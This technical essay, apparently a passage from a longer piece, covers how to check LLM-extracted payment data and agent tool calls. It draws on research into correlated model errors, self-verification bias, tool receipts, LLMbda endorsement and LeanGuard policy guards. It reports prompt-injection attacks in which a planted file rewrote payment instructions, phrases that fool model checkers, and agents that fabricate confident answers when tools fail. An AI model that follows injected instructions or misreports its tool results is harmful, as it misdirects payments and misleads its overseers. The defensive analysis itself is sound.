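The payment agent can use the same remedy for account numbers. The model identifies only the supplier, and the program takes the account number from the supplier file and passes it to the payment tool, so the model can't mistype it. The model can still pick the wrong supplier. Similarly, 22 of the 26 failures in Hoang's filter design came from wrong filter settings, which produced accurate lists that answered a different question from the one asked.

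### Errors in the answer keys

Some of the measured errors come from mistakes in the benchmarks. Goh and Mueller (2025), in *LLM Structured Output Benchmarks are Riddled with Mistakes*, found wrong and inconsistent answers in every public benchmark they examined. They work for Cleanlab, which sells tools for finding such errors, and published corrected datasets. Singh and colleagues estimate that about 3% of their Wikipedia-based records contain an error, too few to explain a twenty-point shortfall.

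In small studies, scoring mistakes can change the conclusion. On one group of conversations, Hoang's filter design at first got 14 of 27 replies correct, while the other design got 16. After Hoang corrected three defects in the test, the filter design got 25 of 25 correct and the other design got 12. Chavan initially counted 23 content errors, but 10 of those were differences in punctuation, such as "TechCorp Inc" without the full stop.

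An answer key can also hide errors. For the real documents in the July *ExtractBench*, LlamaIndex ran several extraction systems and accepted a value as a candidate answer if all of them agreed. If they all misread a date in the same way, the benchmark could mark the wrong date as correct.

### From wrong fields to wrong records

If each of n fields is right with probability p and the errors are independent, the probability that the whole record is right is pⁿ. Ten fields at 97% give

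0.97¹⁰ ≈ 0.74,

so about a quarter of the records contain an error. With the payment record's four fields, the result is 89%.

Independent errors leave close to the smallest possible share of records fully correct. With ten fields that each have a 3% error rate, 70% of records would be fully correct if no two errors fell in the same record, and 97% would be if all the errors fell in the same few records.

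Goh and Mueller's results make it possible to compare real errors with this formula. One of their datasets asks for seven fields from financial texts, such as company, date and amount of money. The third column here is the field accuracy raised to the seventh power:

| Model | Fields right | Records right if errors are independent | Records right, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.9% | 69% | 70.0% |
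| Gemini 3 Pro | 93.5% | 62% | 62.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 92.2% | 57% | 58.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 91.9% | 55% | 55.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 43% | 42.2% |

The formula is within about two points of the measured share for every model, but it does worse on a dataset of personal information with 56 possible categories. GPT-5 got 97.9% of those fields right. If the errors were independent, 30% of records would be entirely correct, but the measured share was 46% because errors tended to fall in the same records.

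Errors cluster even more when a model moves whole records. In *Right Values, Wrong Places*, Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave six open models 48 short records to sort into nested JSON, a task that a simple program can do. Gemma 4 12B kept 97.2% of the values but put only 53.4% in the right place. Of the misplaced values the researchers could trace, 98.6% had moved with the rest of their record. The 31-billion-parameter version made almost no such errors. Three smaller models made none after the researchers sorted the input and had the models write each record under its full path.

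When errors cluster in a few records, more records are correct, but the wrong ones are harder to detect. For example, checking that the amounts on an invoice add up to the total catches a single misread amount, but not a case where the model copied every amount, including the total, from a neighboring invoice.

### Why a plausible wrong value passes

A check on form examines only the record. To never reject a correct record, it must accept every record that would be correct for some letter the company might receive. For any particular letter, all but one of those records are wrong.

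Suppose the rules allow whole-euro amounts up to 5,000 euros and due dates within the next 90 days. That permits 450,000 combinations of amount and date, and for a letter that states both, all but one are wrong. Tightening the rules would also block correct payments. For example, a 14-day limit would reject the invented 31 December date, along with every invoice from a supplier who allows 30 days.

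Models' mistakes also tend to fall inside the permitted range, because a model usually fills a gap with a typical value, and a sensible rule has to allow typical values.

### The cheapest check for each error

The errors that can occur in the payment example need different evidence to detect them. The table starts with the checks that need the least:

| Error | Example | Cheapest check | What still gets through |
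|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong kind of value | "twelve hundred" as the amount | Type | Any wrong number |
| Impossible value | An amount of −1,240 | Range | 1,420 instead of 1,240 |
| Inconsistent values | A due date before the letter's date | Refinement across fields | Errors that agree with each other |
| Value absent from the letter | The invented 31 December | Source match | A value from the wrong place in the letter |
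| Letter itself wrong | A fraudster's account number | Outside lookup | Errors in the outside records |
| Wrong choice of action | Paying an invoice that the supplier has put on hold | None of these | |

**Type.** Checking types takes almost no extra work when they are enforced or validated, but it catches only a small share of errors, even errors about types. *Ranked by the Matcher* (2026) examined a system that extracts entities, such as attackers and malware, from reports on cyberattacks. The type assigned to an entity disagreed with the answer key in 600 cases, while the system's type rules flagged 75. The rules excluded impossible combinations, but most of the wrong types formed possible ones.

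A range check, such as a limit of 5,000 euros, can catch an amount that is a hundred times too large because the model missed a decimal comma. It does not catch an amount that is wrongly small but still permitted. Many European letters write 1,240 euros as "1.240", and a model that reads the full stop as a decimal point returns 1.24. European account numbers allow a stricter test because they contain two check digits that expose any single wrong digit, although a real account number belonging to a fraudster also passes.

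**Refinement across fields.** If the record also contains the net amount and the tax, a program can check that 1,042.02 plus 197.98 makes 1,240.00, so a total of 1,420 would fail. In *Neurosymbolic Information Extraction from Transactional Documents* (2025), the program allows a difference of 0.5% for rounding, which is 6.20 euros here, and skips the check if any of the fields in the sum has no value. The check therefore doesn't run when the model leaves out the tax. The program should record "not checked" as a separate result, because otherwise a record with gaps will look as sound as one that passed.

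**Source match.** Like `verify`, the program searches the letter for each value, which catches the invented due date with the least effort. The search has to recognise different notations, or it will reject the correct amount because the letter prints "1.240,00" and the record contains 1240. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) describes a system that also accepts near matches, with a lower score. A 22-character account number with one wrong digit still matches over 95% of the original, so payment details need an exact match after the program standardises the notation.

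The same system scores a value higher when it is next to a suitable label, such as "Amount Due:". This helps when a letter also mentions last month's invoice, because both amounts are in the text and only one is due. It helps less with the errors that Zhang and colleagues found. If a letter covers two invoices and the model swaps their due dates, both dates still appear in the letter next to the words "due date". To catch the swap, the program has to check that each date belongs to the same invoice number as the amount it is paired with.

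Searching the source for each value in the record also cannot detect omissions. In Hoang's example, all 55 flights in the record were in the source, but 19 others were missing from the record. If a supplier sends a statement listing 74 invoices, the program should count the lines in the statement and compare the total with the number of records.

**Outside lookup.** The company's supplier file can expose a fraudster's account number, but the file may be out of date, or the lookup may fail. Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, introduced faults into the tools of four agents and ran them 2,100 times. The agents gave a confident wrong answer in 6% to 26% of runs. These answers were most common, at up to 38%, when a tool returned only part of the data. When a tool refused access, the agent usually reported the failure. Checking the agents' claims against the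 tools' outputs reduced confident wrong answers from 17.3% to 10.8%. A payment program should therefore treat an incomplete lookup as a failed one.

**Wrong choice of action.** Suppose the supplier writes, "Please hold payment of this invoice until we have replaced the damaged goods." The agent correctly extracts the amount, due date and account number from the letter, and the supplier file confirms the account, but paying now would still be a mistake. The developer could add an `OnHold` case to the schema, but the model would have to choose it, and if it misread the request, every check on the fields would still pass. To catch the error, a person or a model has to reread the letter and work out what the supplier wants.

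## Who may declare a claim verified

`verify`, the function that creates every `VerifiedInvoice`, could include a step that rereads the letter. The compiler ensures that no payment skips `verify`, but it would also accept a version that asks the model "Is this right?" and passes everything that gets a yes. A Verified type is therefore worth only what `verify` checks. Several people or mechanisms could do the checking:

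| Checker | What a pass establishes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| The model itself | The model stands by its answer | It repeats its own misreading |
| A second model | Two models agree | Both misread the letter in the same way |
| Match against the letter | The value appears in the letter | It means something else there, or the letter is forged |
| Record of tool execution | A tool ran and returned this value | The tool returned wrong data |
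| Trusted database | The value equals the official entry | The entry is wrong, outdated or about another supplier |
| A person | Someone judged the claim correct | The reviewer approves without looking |
| Formal proof | The claim follows from stated definitions | The definitions don't fit the real situation |

### How many Verified values are wrong

Suppose 10% of the model's claims are wrong, and a checker passes 20% of the wrong ones and 95% of the right ones. Of 1,000 claims, it passes 20 wrong ones and 855 right ones, so the share of wrong values among those typed Verified is

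20 / (20 + 855) ≈ 2.3%.

That is much better than 10%, but the label also makes later code stop checking. The checker rejects 125 claims, of which 45 are right, so staff review over a third of the rejected claims unnecessarily. The checker could pass at most about 4% of the wrong claims to get below the 0.5% error rate that the company can tolerate, even for single claims.

### A model checking its own answers

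In *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), six small open models answered questions about medical images and then judged their own answers in a fresh conversation. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers. If a checker accepted 71.0% of wrong claims and 95% of right ones, 7.7% of the Verified values in the example would be wrong.

The models were also especially lenient towards their own wrong answers. Each model judged wrong answers from all six, with the authorship hidden. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was in general and how convincing each model's errors were, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 2.3 to 8.5 times higher when the judge had written it.

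Having the model answer again without seeing its first answer did not solve the problem, because 79.0% of wrong answers came back the same or in a compatible form. A narrower test helped somewhat. Without seeing its answer or a rival answer, the model described one visual detail that would distinguish them, and that description decided the verdict. For a date that might be 11 or 17 December, the equivalent would be to ask only for the second digit of the day. The test overturned 23.9% of the wrong acceptances and 12.1% of the right ones.

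A frontier model reading a clean letter would probably do better than these models did on medical images. Still, a model's stated confidence is a poor substitute for a check. Mason and Anand (2026), in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*, found that stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.28 to 0.36 in four small open models. A score below 0.5 means the models tended to be more confident when they were wrong. Half the questions were designed to provoke fabrication, for example by asking about people who don't exist.

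### A second model and shared blind spots

Using a different model to check a claim avoids a model's bias towards its own answers, but the second model may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often agree even when both are wrong, and that more accurate models agree more. On one benchmark, two models from different companies with no publicly stated connection gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong.

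A majority vote among models isn't enough to verify a claim, because models often make the same mistake. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions.

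Shared blind spots raise the 2.3% figure in two ways. First, the checker's 20% pass rate may have been measured on errors from another source, such as ones a tester made up. If the checker shares the model's blind spots, it will pass more than 20% of the errors this model makes. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, therefore recommends measuring a checker on the model's own errors.

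Second, repeated checks help less than they seem to. Let α be the probability that a particular wrong claim passes one check. Han shows that the share of wrong claims that pass k checks is the average of αᵏ. If α is 0.2 for every claim, two checks pass 4% of the wrong ones. But suppose one wrong claim in ten always passes and the others pass one time in nine. The average is still 20%, but two checks now pass 11%. If each check also rejects 5% of the right claims independently, the share of wrong values among those typed Verified is:

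| Checks passed | Same chance for every wrong claim | One wrong claim in ten always passes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 2 | 0.49% | 1.35% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 1.29% |
| 4 | 0.02% | 1.35% |

In the last column, the fourth check makes the result worse. Almost all the remaining wrong claims are ones the checker never catches, so the extra check mainly removes correct ones. Han recommends changing the kind of evidence or the model family instead of adding checks. *HALLMARK* (2026), a test of models that check citations, offers similar evidence. Two models missed the same thirty invented references, and the paper suggests looking such references up in a database.

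Model-based checkers also differ in which errors they make. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of automatic verifiers, cites one language model that passed 33.6% of wrong maths answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Another verifier, AceMath-7B-RM, passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but rejected 39.2% of right ones. If 10% of claims were wrong, 4.3% of the values marked Verified by the first checker would be wrong, compared with 0.4% for the second. The second checker would meet the company's standard for single claims, but staff would have to release about two in five correct claims by hand.

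Letting models write checking programs doesn't remove the trade-off. In *VerifierBench* (2026), 19 models wrote programs to check agents' work. Depending on the model, the programs accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. GPT-6 Astra ranked first, but no model came close to perfect agreement with the correct verdicts.

Average error rates also apply only when nobody is trying to fool the checker. *Checking the Checkers* reports that single symbols or stock opening phrases raised the average rate of false acceptances to 80.6% for Llama-3-70B and 14.6% for GPT-4o. A fraudster who writes the supplier's letter chooses some of the text the checker reads. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) therefore requires the chance of passing a false claim to stay below a limit, whatever strategy an adversary uses.

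### A passage that supports the value

A match against the letter doesn't depend on a model's opinion, unless the model also chooses the passage. A program can easily confirm that the sentence in a `Found` value appears in the letter, but it can't easily confirm that the sentence supports the date.

In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) tested cited passages by giving a model only the passage and asking the question again. Passages that models cited for their own answers reproduced the answer in 65% of cases for GPT-4o-mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. Their system, BLIP, searches for a short passage that reproduces the answer, at a cost similar to asking the original question.

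A passage that passes this test can still support a false answer. For the undated letter, the model might take the line "1 December 2026", assume thirty days, and return 31 December every time. A person who reads the passage would see where the answer came from and notice at once that the passage gives no due date.

### Proof-Carrying Numbers

A trusted database can supply the correct value itself. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, describes a protocol from the World Bank for chatbots that quote statistics:

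1. The program fetches figures from an official source. Each arrives as a claim with an identifier, an indicator, a country, a year, a value and a unit.
2. The model writes its answer and puts each number inside a tag that names a claim.
3. The software that displays the answer looks up the claim and compares the values under a stated policy, such as exact equality or equality after rounding.
4. It gives a matching number a badge (*Verified*) and a mismatched one a warning (*Flagged*). A number without a tag (*Bare*) appears without a mark, which means that it is unverified.

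In Solatorio's example, the database gives the Philippines' economic growth in 2024 as 5.69201612823412%. The model wrote 5.69%, so the software displayed a warning because the policy required an exact match. A policy of rounding to two decimals would have accepted it. Looser policies can accept wrong figures because the rule rounds both numbers before comparing them. With rounding to whole numbers, a displayed 6.4% would also be marked as verified.

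The design is *fail-closed*, meaning a number is unverified unless a check succeeds. If the model omits a tag, the number gets no badge. The model can't add a badge by writing a tick, because the display software ignores such marks. A payment program could apply the same rule by refusing any value that has no matching claim.

However, the model chooses which claim to name. If it writes that Indonesia grew by 5.69% and tags the number with the Philippine claim, the values match and the badge appears. The protocol guarantees only that a number matches a source, and Solatorio warns that readers may take the badge as approval of the whole answer. The protocol also doesn't cover numbers that the model calculates, such as totals. Solatorio doesn't report how often models tag their numbers correctly.

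### Tool receipts

An agent also makes claims about its own work, such as "I searched the payment history and found no earlier payment". *Tool Receipts, Not Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (Basu, 2026) describes NabaOS, a system that checks these claims against a record of what the tools did. The program around the model runs each tool and writes a receipt with the tool's name, fingerprints of its input and output, the number of results, and key facts such as names or prices. The program signs the receipt with a secret key that the model can't access, so the model can't forge a receipt for a search that never happened.

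The model then writes its answer, assigns each claim to one of six categories and names the receipt that supports it. The category determines the check:

| Category | Example | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Direct tool output | "The file lists two accounts" | The receipt has the same count and facts |
| Inference | "The supplier seems impatient" | The facts behind it are in a receipt |
| Comparison | "This invoice resembles the last one" | The comparison is valid |
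| Outside source | "The bank's website says so" | The program fetched that page |
| Absence | "There was no earlier payment" | The tool returned no results |
| No evidence | "Suppliers usually allow thirty days" | None, so the system flags the claim |

Basu tested NabaOS on 1,800 agent responses, 1,200 of which contained an error that Basu had inserted. It detected 91% of the errors and wrongly flagged 4% of the clean responses, and it added 12 milliseconds per response and no cost per request. Asking the model twice and comparing the answers detected 45%, wrongly flagged 12% and took 3 to 5 seconds. Detection varied with the type of error:

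| Inserted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Tool call that never happened | 94.2% |
| False claim that nothing was found | 91.3% |
| Wrong fact | 89.1% |
| Wrong count | 87.6% |
| Inference presented as fact | 82.3% |
| Source that the agent never fetched | 78.4% |

Each type had the same number of cases, so the overall rate should be the average of these six figures, which is 87%, not 91%. Basu doesn't explain the difference. If one response in ten were wrong, the higher rate would leave errors in about 1.0% of the responses that passed, and the lower rate in about 1.5%.

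Claims in responses that NabaOS rated "Fully Verified" were correct 98.7% of the time. Most of the incorrect claims matched their receipts, but the tool had returned wrong data. The test may overstate the system's performance, since inserted errors can be easier to catch than errors a model makes itself. The method depends on models categorising their claims, which they did in 85% to 92% of responses. NabaOS treats the remaining responses as having no evidence.

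### Conditions on tool results

*ToolGate* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2026) instead checks each tool call before and after it runs. A *precondition* must hold before the call, for example that the program has identified which supplier to look up. A *postcondition* must hold before the result enters a store of trusted facts. On one benchmark, these conditions rejected 29.4% of attempted calls, 17.6% before the tool ran and 11.8% afterwards. With GPT-5.2, the average success rate across three groups of tasks was 57.0% with both conditions, 46.2% without postconditions and 37.6% without either.

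The conditions clearly help agents, but they can be too weak to make a fact trustworthy. In one example, the "semantic" condition on a video search only requires each result to have a title and a web address. By that standard, a supplier file entry with any account number would be a verified fact. Many of the rejected results were empty. Rejecting those makes sense when an empty list means the search failed, but a search for earlier payments of the same invoice should usually return nothing.

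### People and proofs

A person can notice that the supplier asked the company to hold payment, but careful reading takes time. Lin and colleagues work with journalists who extract police officers' names from more than 3,500 cases. One document is 35 pages long, and the journalists often check the answers by reading documents themselves. A keyword search cut the review time to one-seventh, but it missed relevant passages and flagged irrelevant ones.

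A reviewer also needs to see the original document. Mason and Anand prove that a chain of checkers gains no information if each sees only what the previous one passed on. The proof doesn't apply if a later checker goes back to the original document.

Mason and Anand's proof also illustrates the limits of formal proofs. Software has checked that their conclusion follows from their definitions, but they note that this does not show the definitions describe real systems. Basu gives another example, *zero-knowledge proofs*, which can show that a particular model produced an output without anyone rerunning the model. These proofs take minutes per query, and they do not show that the output is true, because a model can run exactly as intended and still invent a date.

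### Endorsement in the LLMbda calculus

Whatever the check, some line of code has to promote the value from untrusted to trusted. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026), in *AI Agents, Conversations, and Information Flow*, make that step an explicit operation in LLMbda, a small programming language for agents. Each value carries a label that says whether it is trusted and whether it is secret. For the supplier's letter, the labels would work like this:

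1. The program labels the text of the letter as untrusted.
2. Anything computed from the text gets the same label, including the reply of a model that has read it. If the program branches on an untrusted value, the results of that branch are untrusted too.
3. The payment tool tests the labels of its arguments and stops if one is untrusted.
4. To pay anyway, the program must call `endorse`, which changes the label to trusted and leaves the value as it is.

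The central theorem is a form of *noninterference*. If a program that doesn't use `endorse` is run twice and only the untrusted inputs change, the trusted results have the same probabilities, except for differences that arise because some runs stop early or never finish. A fraudster who rewrites the letter can therefore prevent a payment but can't change one that depends only on trusted values. Garby and colleagues proved this in Lean for every program in the language, including code that a model writes during a run. Under a second theorem, endorsing untrusted data can't cause secrets to leak.

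The theorems don't cover when endorsement is justified, and the operation checks nothing, like `endorse` in EnerJ. One cautious use is to endorse only a choice from a short list. If an untrusted email can influence only which of n categories the agent picks, it can convey at most log₂ n bits. This limits an attacker's control, but even one bit can determine whether the agent makes a payment.

Garby and colleagues tested an agent on AgentDojo's banking tasks, with three models and 1,296 attacked runs. All but two attacks failed. In about two-thirds of the task-attack combinations, the plan the model wrote before reading untrusted data would never include the steps the attack needed. Both successful attacks involved the same task, in which the agent reads a file and follows the payment instructions in it. The attacker had replaced those instructions, and the agent's program endorsed the replacements.

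The best argument for endorsement is that it shows an auditor where a program extends trust. The auditor can search for `endorse` or `verify` and check what evidence each of those few places requires. In a program without labels, any line that uses a model's output might extend trust implicitly. Because endorsements are explicit, researchers can also disable them to measure their effect. When Garby and colleagues did this, the number of attack-free runs completed fell from 36 to 30 of 48 for one model and from 31 to 26 for another, and the attack that had succeeded no longer worked.

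This argument is strongest when developers write the endorsements. In the banking test, the planning model wrote them into each new program before seeing untrusted data. An injected instruction therefore couldn't add one, but an auditor would have to read every program. A company could instead allow endorsement only inside `verify`, where developers can review the check once and test it on real errors.

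### When a Verified label stops being true

A label can become wrong between the time `verify` assigns it and the time the program uses it. Suppose the program checks an account number against the supplier file on 2 December and schedules a transfer for 31 December. If the supplier closes the account on 15 December, the invoice still has the old number and the type `VerifiedInvoice`.

Security researchers call this a *time-of-check to time-of-use* flaw. For agents that use websites, the gap between the check and the action can be only a few seconds. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) explains that the page can change while the model decides what to do, and that the browser offers no way to check the page and act on it in a single step. *Mind the Gap* (2025) proposes rewriting prompts, monitoring for risky sequences of tool calls, and combining the two calls into one where possible. According to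 the survey *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), these measures together reduced the share of runs with such flaws from 12% to 8%.

The payment tool should look up the account again just before it sends the money, because "this is the supplier's current account" can become false at any time. A claim such as "this letter gives 31 December as the due date" doesn't need a second check as long as the letter is the same. A Verified value should include the time of the check and the version of the source, and an expiry date if the fact can change.

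Even a label that is still true can mislead if another part of the program uses the value for a different purpose. `verify` may confirm that the letter demands 1,240 euros. If the accounting system later reads the same value as the amount that the company owes, it relies on a check that nobody made, because the supplier may have charged too much. More specific types can prevent this:

```rust
fn schedule_transfer(
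    amount: StatedInLetter<Money>,
    due_date: StatedInLetter<Date>,
    account: InSupplierFile<Account>,
) { /* ... */ }

fn record_debt(amount: AgreedInContract<Money>) { /* ... */ }
```

Passing the amount from the letter to `record_debt` now causes a compile error, so the developer has to add a check against the contract. A reviewer can also see from the signature of `schedule_transfer` that the program pays whatever amount is demanded in the letter.

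## What deployed agents check, and what strict checking costs

A type like `StatedInLetter<Date>` protects a payment only if a developer has written the check behind it. Weng and colleagues measured how often developers write the checks their programs need, using 496 LLM call sites in 40 popular open-source agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI. In these agents, 48% of model outputs either determine which operations run or run as code. Of these outputs, 73% go only to the program or to other models, so nobody sees them before they take effect.

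### How to find a check that isn't there

Weng and colleagues drew up two lists of checks for every task that a call site performs, one of the checks it needs and one of the checks it has. Four AI agents, all running on GPT-5.6 Sol, divided the work:

1. A specification agent read the code and described what the call has to achieve, leaving out how the program checks it.
2. A derivation agent saw only this description and wrote the *expected contract*, the constraints that the call needs. It could include a constraint only if it could name a failure that would occur without it, and only if the constraint rejected no legitimate output.
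3. An extraction agent saw only the code and wrote the *implemented contract*, the constraints that the program already imposes.
4. A comparison agent matched the two.

The derivation agent never saw the code because an analyst who reads the code first tends to overlook what its developers overlooked. If the payment agent's description were "find the date by which the supplier wants to be paid", an analyst who read only that would expect a check that the letter states the date, even if the code checks only the date's format.

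A model therefore wrote the standard used to judge these programs. Two reviewers who had not seen the code examined every expected contract, and a third settled disagreements, but all three also co-wrote the study. They found that 48 descriptions revealed too much about the implementation, though excluding those changed the share of unmet constraints by less than one percentage point. Another team might still write somewhat stricter or looser contracts, so the exact percentages are less certain than the overall pattern.

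### Many checks, few complete contracts

The code checks something both before and after the call at 82% of call sites, but the programs do not fully meet 63% of the expected constraints. Only 5.3% of call sites satisfy their whole contract.

The 5.3% partly reflects strict counting, since a single gap is enough to fail. A task typically has four expected constraints. If a program had an independent 37% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all four only 1.9% of the time. Most gaps are also partial. The program has no matching check for 15% of the expected constraints, and for 39% it has a check that covers only some values or some code paths.

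Programs do worst at checking replies, although they check them often. They enforce 97% of their existing constraints on replies in code, but 72% of the expected constraints have a gap. The code typically tests whether a reply parses, but not whether, for example, the chosen tool is one the program offered. Many other rules exist only in the prompt. The prompt in TradingAgents, a financial agent, limits the model to eight market indicators and requires their exact names, but the code checks only that the reply contains a tool call. Outputs that steer the program get little extra protection. At the call sites that produce them, 61% of expected constraints have a gap, compared with 66% elsewhere.

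Ten patterns account for 99% of the 1,697 gaps. These are the six most common, with examples of how each could appear in the payment agent:

| Pattern | Gaps | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Unchecked inputs | 330 | The program sends the model a blank scan |
| Unchecked content | 253 | It accepts a due date without searching the letter |
| Partial format check | 249 | It checks that a date is present but not that it is a real date |
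| Underspecified prompt | 242 | The prompt doesn't cover letters with two dates |
| Fail-open handling | 146 | It pays when `verify` crashes |
| Unvalidated action | 138 | It runs a tool that it never offered |

*Fail-open* code treats a failed check as a passed one. STORM, a program that writes encyclopedia-style articles, comes close to this. It asks a model whether a topic is appropriate and rejects the topic only if the reply begins with "No", so a lowercase "no" or a refusal to answer counts as approval. If the reply were a sum type with the cases `Appropriate` and `Inappropriate`, a refusal would match neither, and the developer would have to decide how to handle it.

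### Small patches for 38 failures

Most of the gaps do little harm. Weng and colleagues set aside 83% of them, often because the gap arose before the model replied or because another check stopped the bad value. They traced the most serious of the rest to 60 faults and reproduced 38 of these. Some faults occurred without an attacker. For example, in all five test runs of JARVIS, an agent that selects AI tools for a task, the model named a tool that was not among the candidates, and the program accepted it.

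Small patches, from 1 to 366 lines long, stopped all 38 failures as originally reproduced. They fully fixed 23 of the faults and partly fixed the other 15. Some of those 15 would need a check that judges what a text means, and others would need stronger isolation of the program. Existing tests could run offline for 19 of the patched faults, and all of them passed, but these tests don't measure how many legitimate requests the patches now block.

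### LeanGuard

Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) measured that cost for a stricter design in *LEANGUARD*. Their system, LeanGuard, checks every tool call against a policy written in Lean before the tool runs. It takes facts from the organisation's database and ignores what the model asserts. Even if the model writes that a customer has approved an exchange, the policy requires a confirmation from a trusted screen. Each confirmation covers one exact exchange and works only once.

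A policy contains permits (p), requirements (r) and prohibitions (f). LeanGuard allows a call only if

(p₁ ∨ p₂ ∨ …) ∧ (r₁ ∧ r₂ ∧ …) ∧ ¬(f₁ ∨ f₂ ∨ …) ∧ no rule produced an error.

For the company, a permit might let the agent use the payment tool, and a requirement might be that the supplier file lists the account. Under the final condition, LeanGuard denies a call when evidence is missing. Suppose a prohibition covers payments to suppliers on a fraud list, and the list fails to load. If the program recorded the failed lookup as "false", the prohibition would not apply. LeanGuard instead treats the failure as an error and denies the call.

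Sankar and colleagues ran five Qwen models, with 0.8 to 27 billion parameters, on 278 customer service tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark for agents that must follow a company's rules. Some denied tool calls returned only a notice that they had not run. Others also returned feedback, meaning the rule the call broke and a hint.

| | No guard | Bare denial | Denial with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden calls executed | at least 33 | 0 | 0 |
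| Tasks completed | 72.7% | 68.9% | 70.9% |

The zero violation counts follow from the design, because LeanGuard runs only the calls that the policy allows and the researchers counted violations of the same policy. A less circular check used a model as a judge and also covered rules missing from the Lean policy. The judge flagged violations in 9.7% of unguarded runs and 6.5% of runs with feedback.

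The 33 forbidden calls occurred in 2% of the unguarded runs. Preventing them lowered the task completion rate by 3.8 percentage points when the agent received only a denial, and by 1.8 points when the denial came with feedback. The 1.8-point drop is small enough to be chance. The whole loss came from the retail tasks. Overcautious rules may explain some of it, since 164 of the 1,702 calls that LeanGuard stopped broke only rules stricter than the benchmark's own.

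### An agent that could only read

LeanGuard's results look far worse on a second test, the prompt-injection benchmark DTap. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%.

The permissions in this test explain almost all of that drop. The agents could read a customer's records and public data, but the policy gave them no permission to change anything. They could not book a trip, place a trade or send an email, even when the task required it. Sankar and colleagues examined the 1,918 ordinary tasks that agents completed only without the guard:

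| First obstacle | Tasks |
|---|---|
| The policy denied the registration of a patient | 992 |
| Another change lacked permission or approval | 810 |
| LeanGuard lacked a fact or could not work out a call's effect | 103 |
| None (the runs differed by chance) | 13 |

In telecom, where ordinary tasks rarely change anything, the task success rate was 75.1% without LeanGuard and 75.3% with it. LeanGuard cut the success rate of direct attacks from 55.1% to 2.4%.

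A payment agent with these permissions could read every letter but couldn't pay any invoices. This restriction also makes the security results look better, because an attack that needs a payment can't succeed. The test therefore doesn't show how well LeanGuard would separate good payments from bad ones if the policy allowed some of them. The τ²-bench figures better indicate how much a policy that fits the work reduces task completion. The Slack policies tested with ELBA fall between these two cases, reducing the number of completed tasks by a third or more.

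### Retry, repair, ask or stop

LeanGuard's 1,613 policy denials on τ²-bench suggest how often each response to a rejection is appropriate:

| What the denied call needed | Denials | Response in a payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| A different tool | 534 | Retry with the list of permitted tools |
| An earlier step | 298 | Look up the supplier, then retry |
| Different argument values | 252 | Repair the value or ask staff |
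| Nothing, because the action was already done | 191 | Stop |
| The customer's approval | 185 | Ask a person |
| Nothing, because the policy rules the action out | 153 | Stop |

About one denial in five should end the attempt, and a program that retries after every rejection handles those badly. When a denial came without feedback, agents repeated the same call and were denied again 30% of the time, compared with 22% when it came with feedback. Feedback also raised the share of denied actions that agents completed after meeting the missing requirement, from 5.5% to 9.1%.

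After the runs ended, Sankar and colleagues also used Lean to search for repairs to the denied calls. For 88 of the 252 denials caused by argument values, it found a changed call and proved that the policy allows it, in a median of 2 milliseconds. Most of these repairs sent a refund to the original payment method. The proof shows that the policy allows the changed call, not that the user wants it, so the developer has to specify which changes are acceptable. For example, if a company owes 6,000 euros but its limit blocks the payment, lowering the amount to 5,000 makes the call permissible but leaves 1,000 euros unpaid.

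Mistakes are easier to repair if the program finds them early. When a model generates types, workflows or policies, Pact, a typed language for agent workflows, immediately checks them against the surrounding program. A payment agent built this way could reject a faulty plan before any later step relied on it.

A program also needs a rule for when to stop retrying. *Hybrid AI Patterns* (Handschuh, Wiegand and Raichle, 2026) recommends a fixed limit on attempts and an earlier stop if the same error message comes back. A program should never automatically retry a payment after the bank's service times out, because the transfer may already have gone through. LeanGuard therefore records each call before running it and doesn't repeat a call whose outcome is unknown.

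### When a retry only satisfies the checker

Every retry gives the model another chance to find the right value, but also another chance to get a wrong one past the check. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) gives a formula for this. Let s be the probability that an attempt passes, and b the probability that it passes and is wrong. If the program retries until an attempt passes, the accepted value is wrong with probability

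q = b / s,

and the program needs 1/s attempts on average. For the earlier checker, which passed 20 wrong claims and 855 right ones out of 1,000, b is 0.02 and s is 0.875, so q is about 2.3%, the same as without retries.

The average hides the letters for which no right answer is available. If a letter has no due date and the schema has no `NotStated` case, every value that passes is wrong, so b = s and q = 1. A limit on attempts helps only partly. Suppose `verify` mistakenly passes 5% of invented dates. With one attempt, the chance of paying on an invented date is 5%. With up to ten independent attempts, it is

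1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%.

Retries work well for mistakes of form. Verma (2026), in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, returned the validation error to the model after each failure. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed all 475 first attempts because it wrapped each one in a Markdown code fence, but retries produced valid output in 451 cases. Verma measured only form, so some of those outputs may have had wrong contents.

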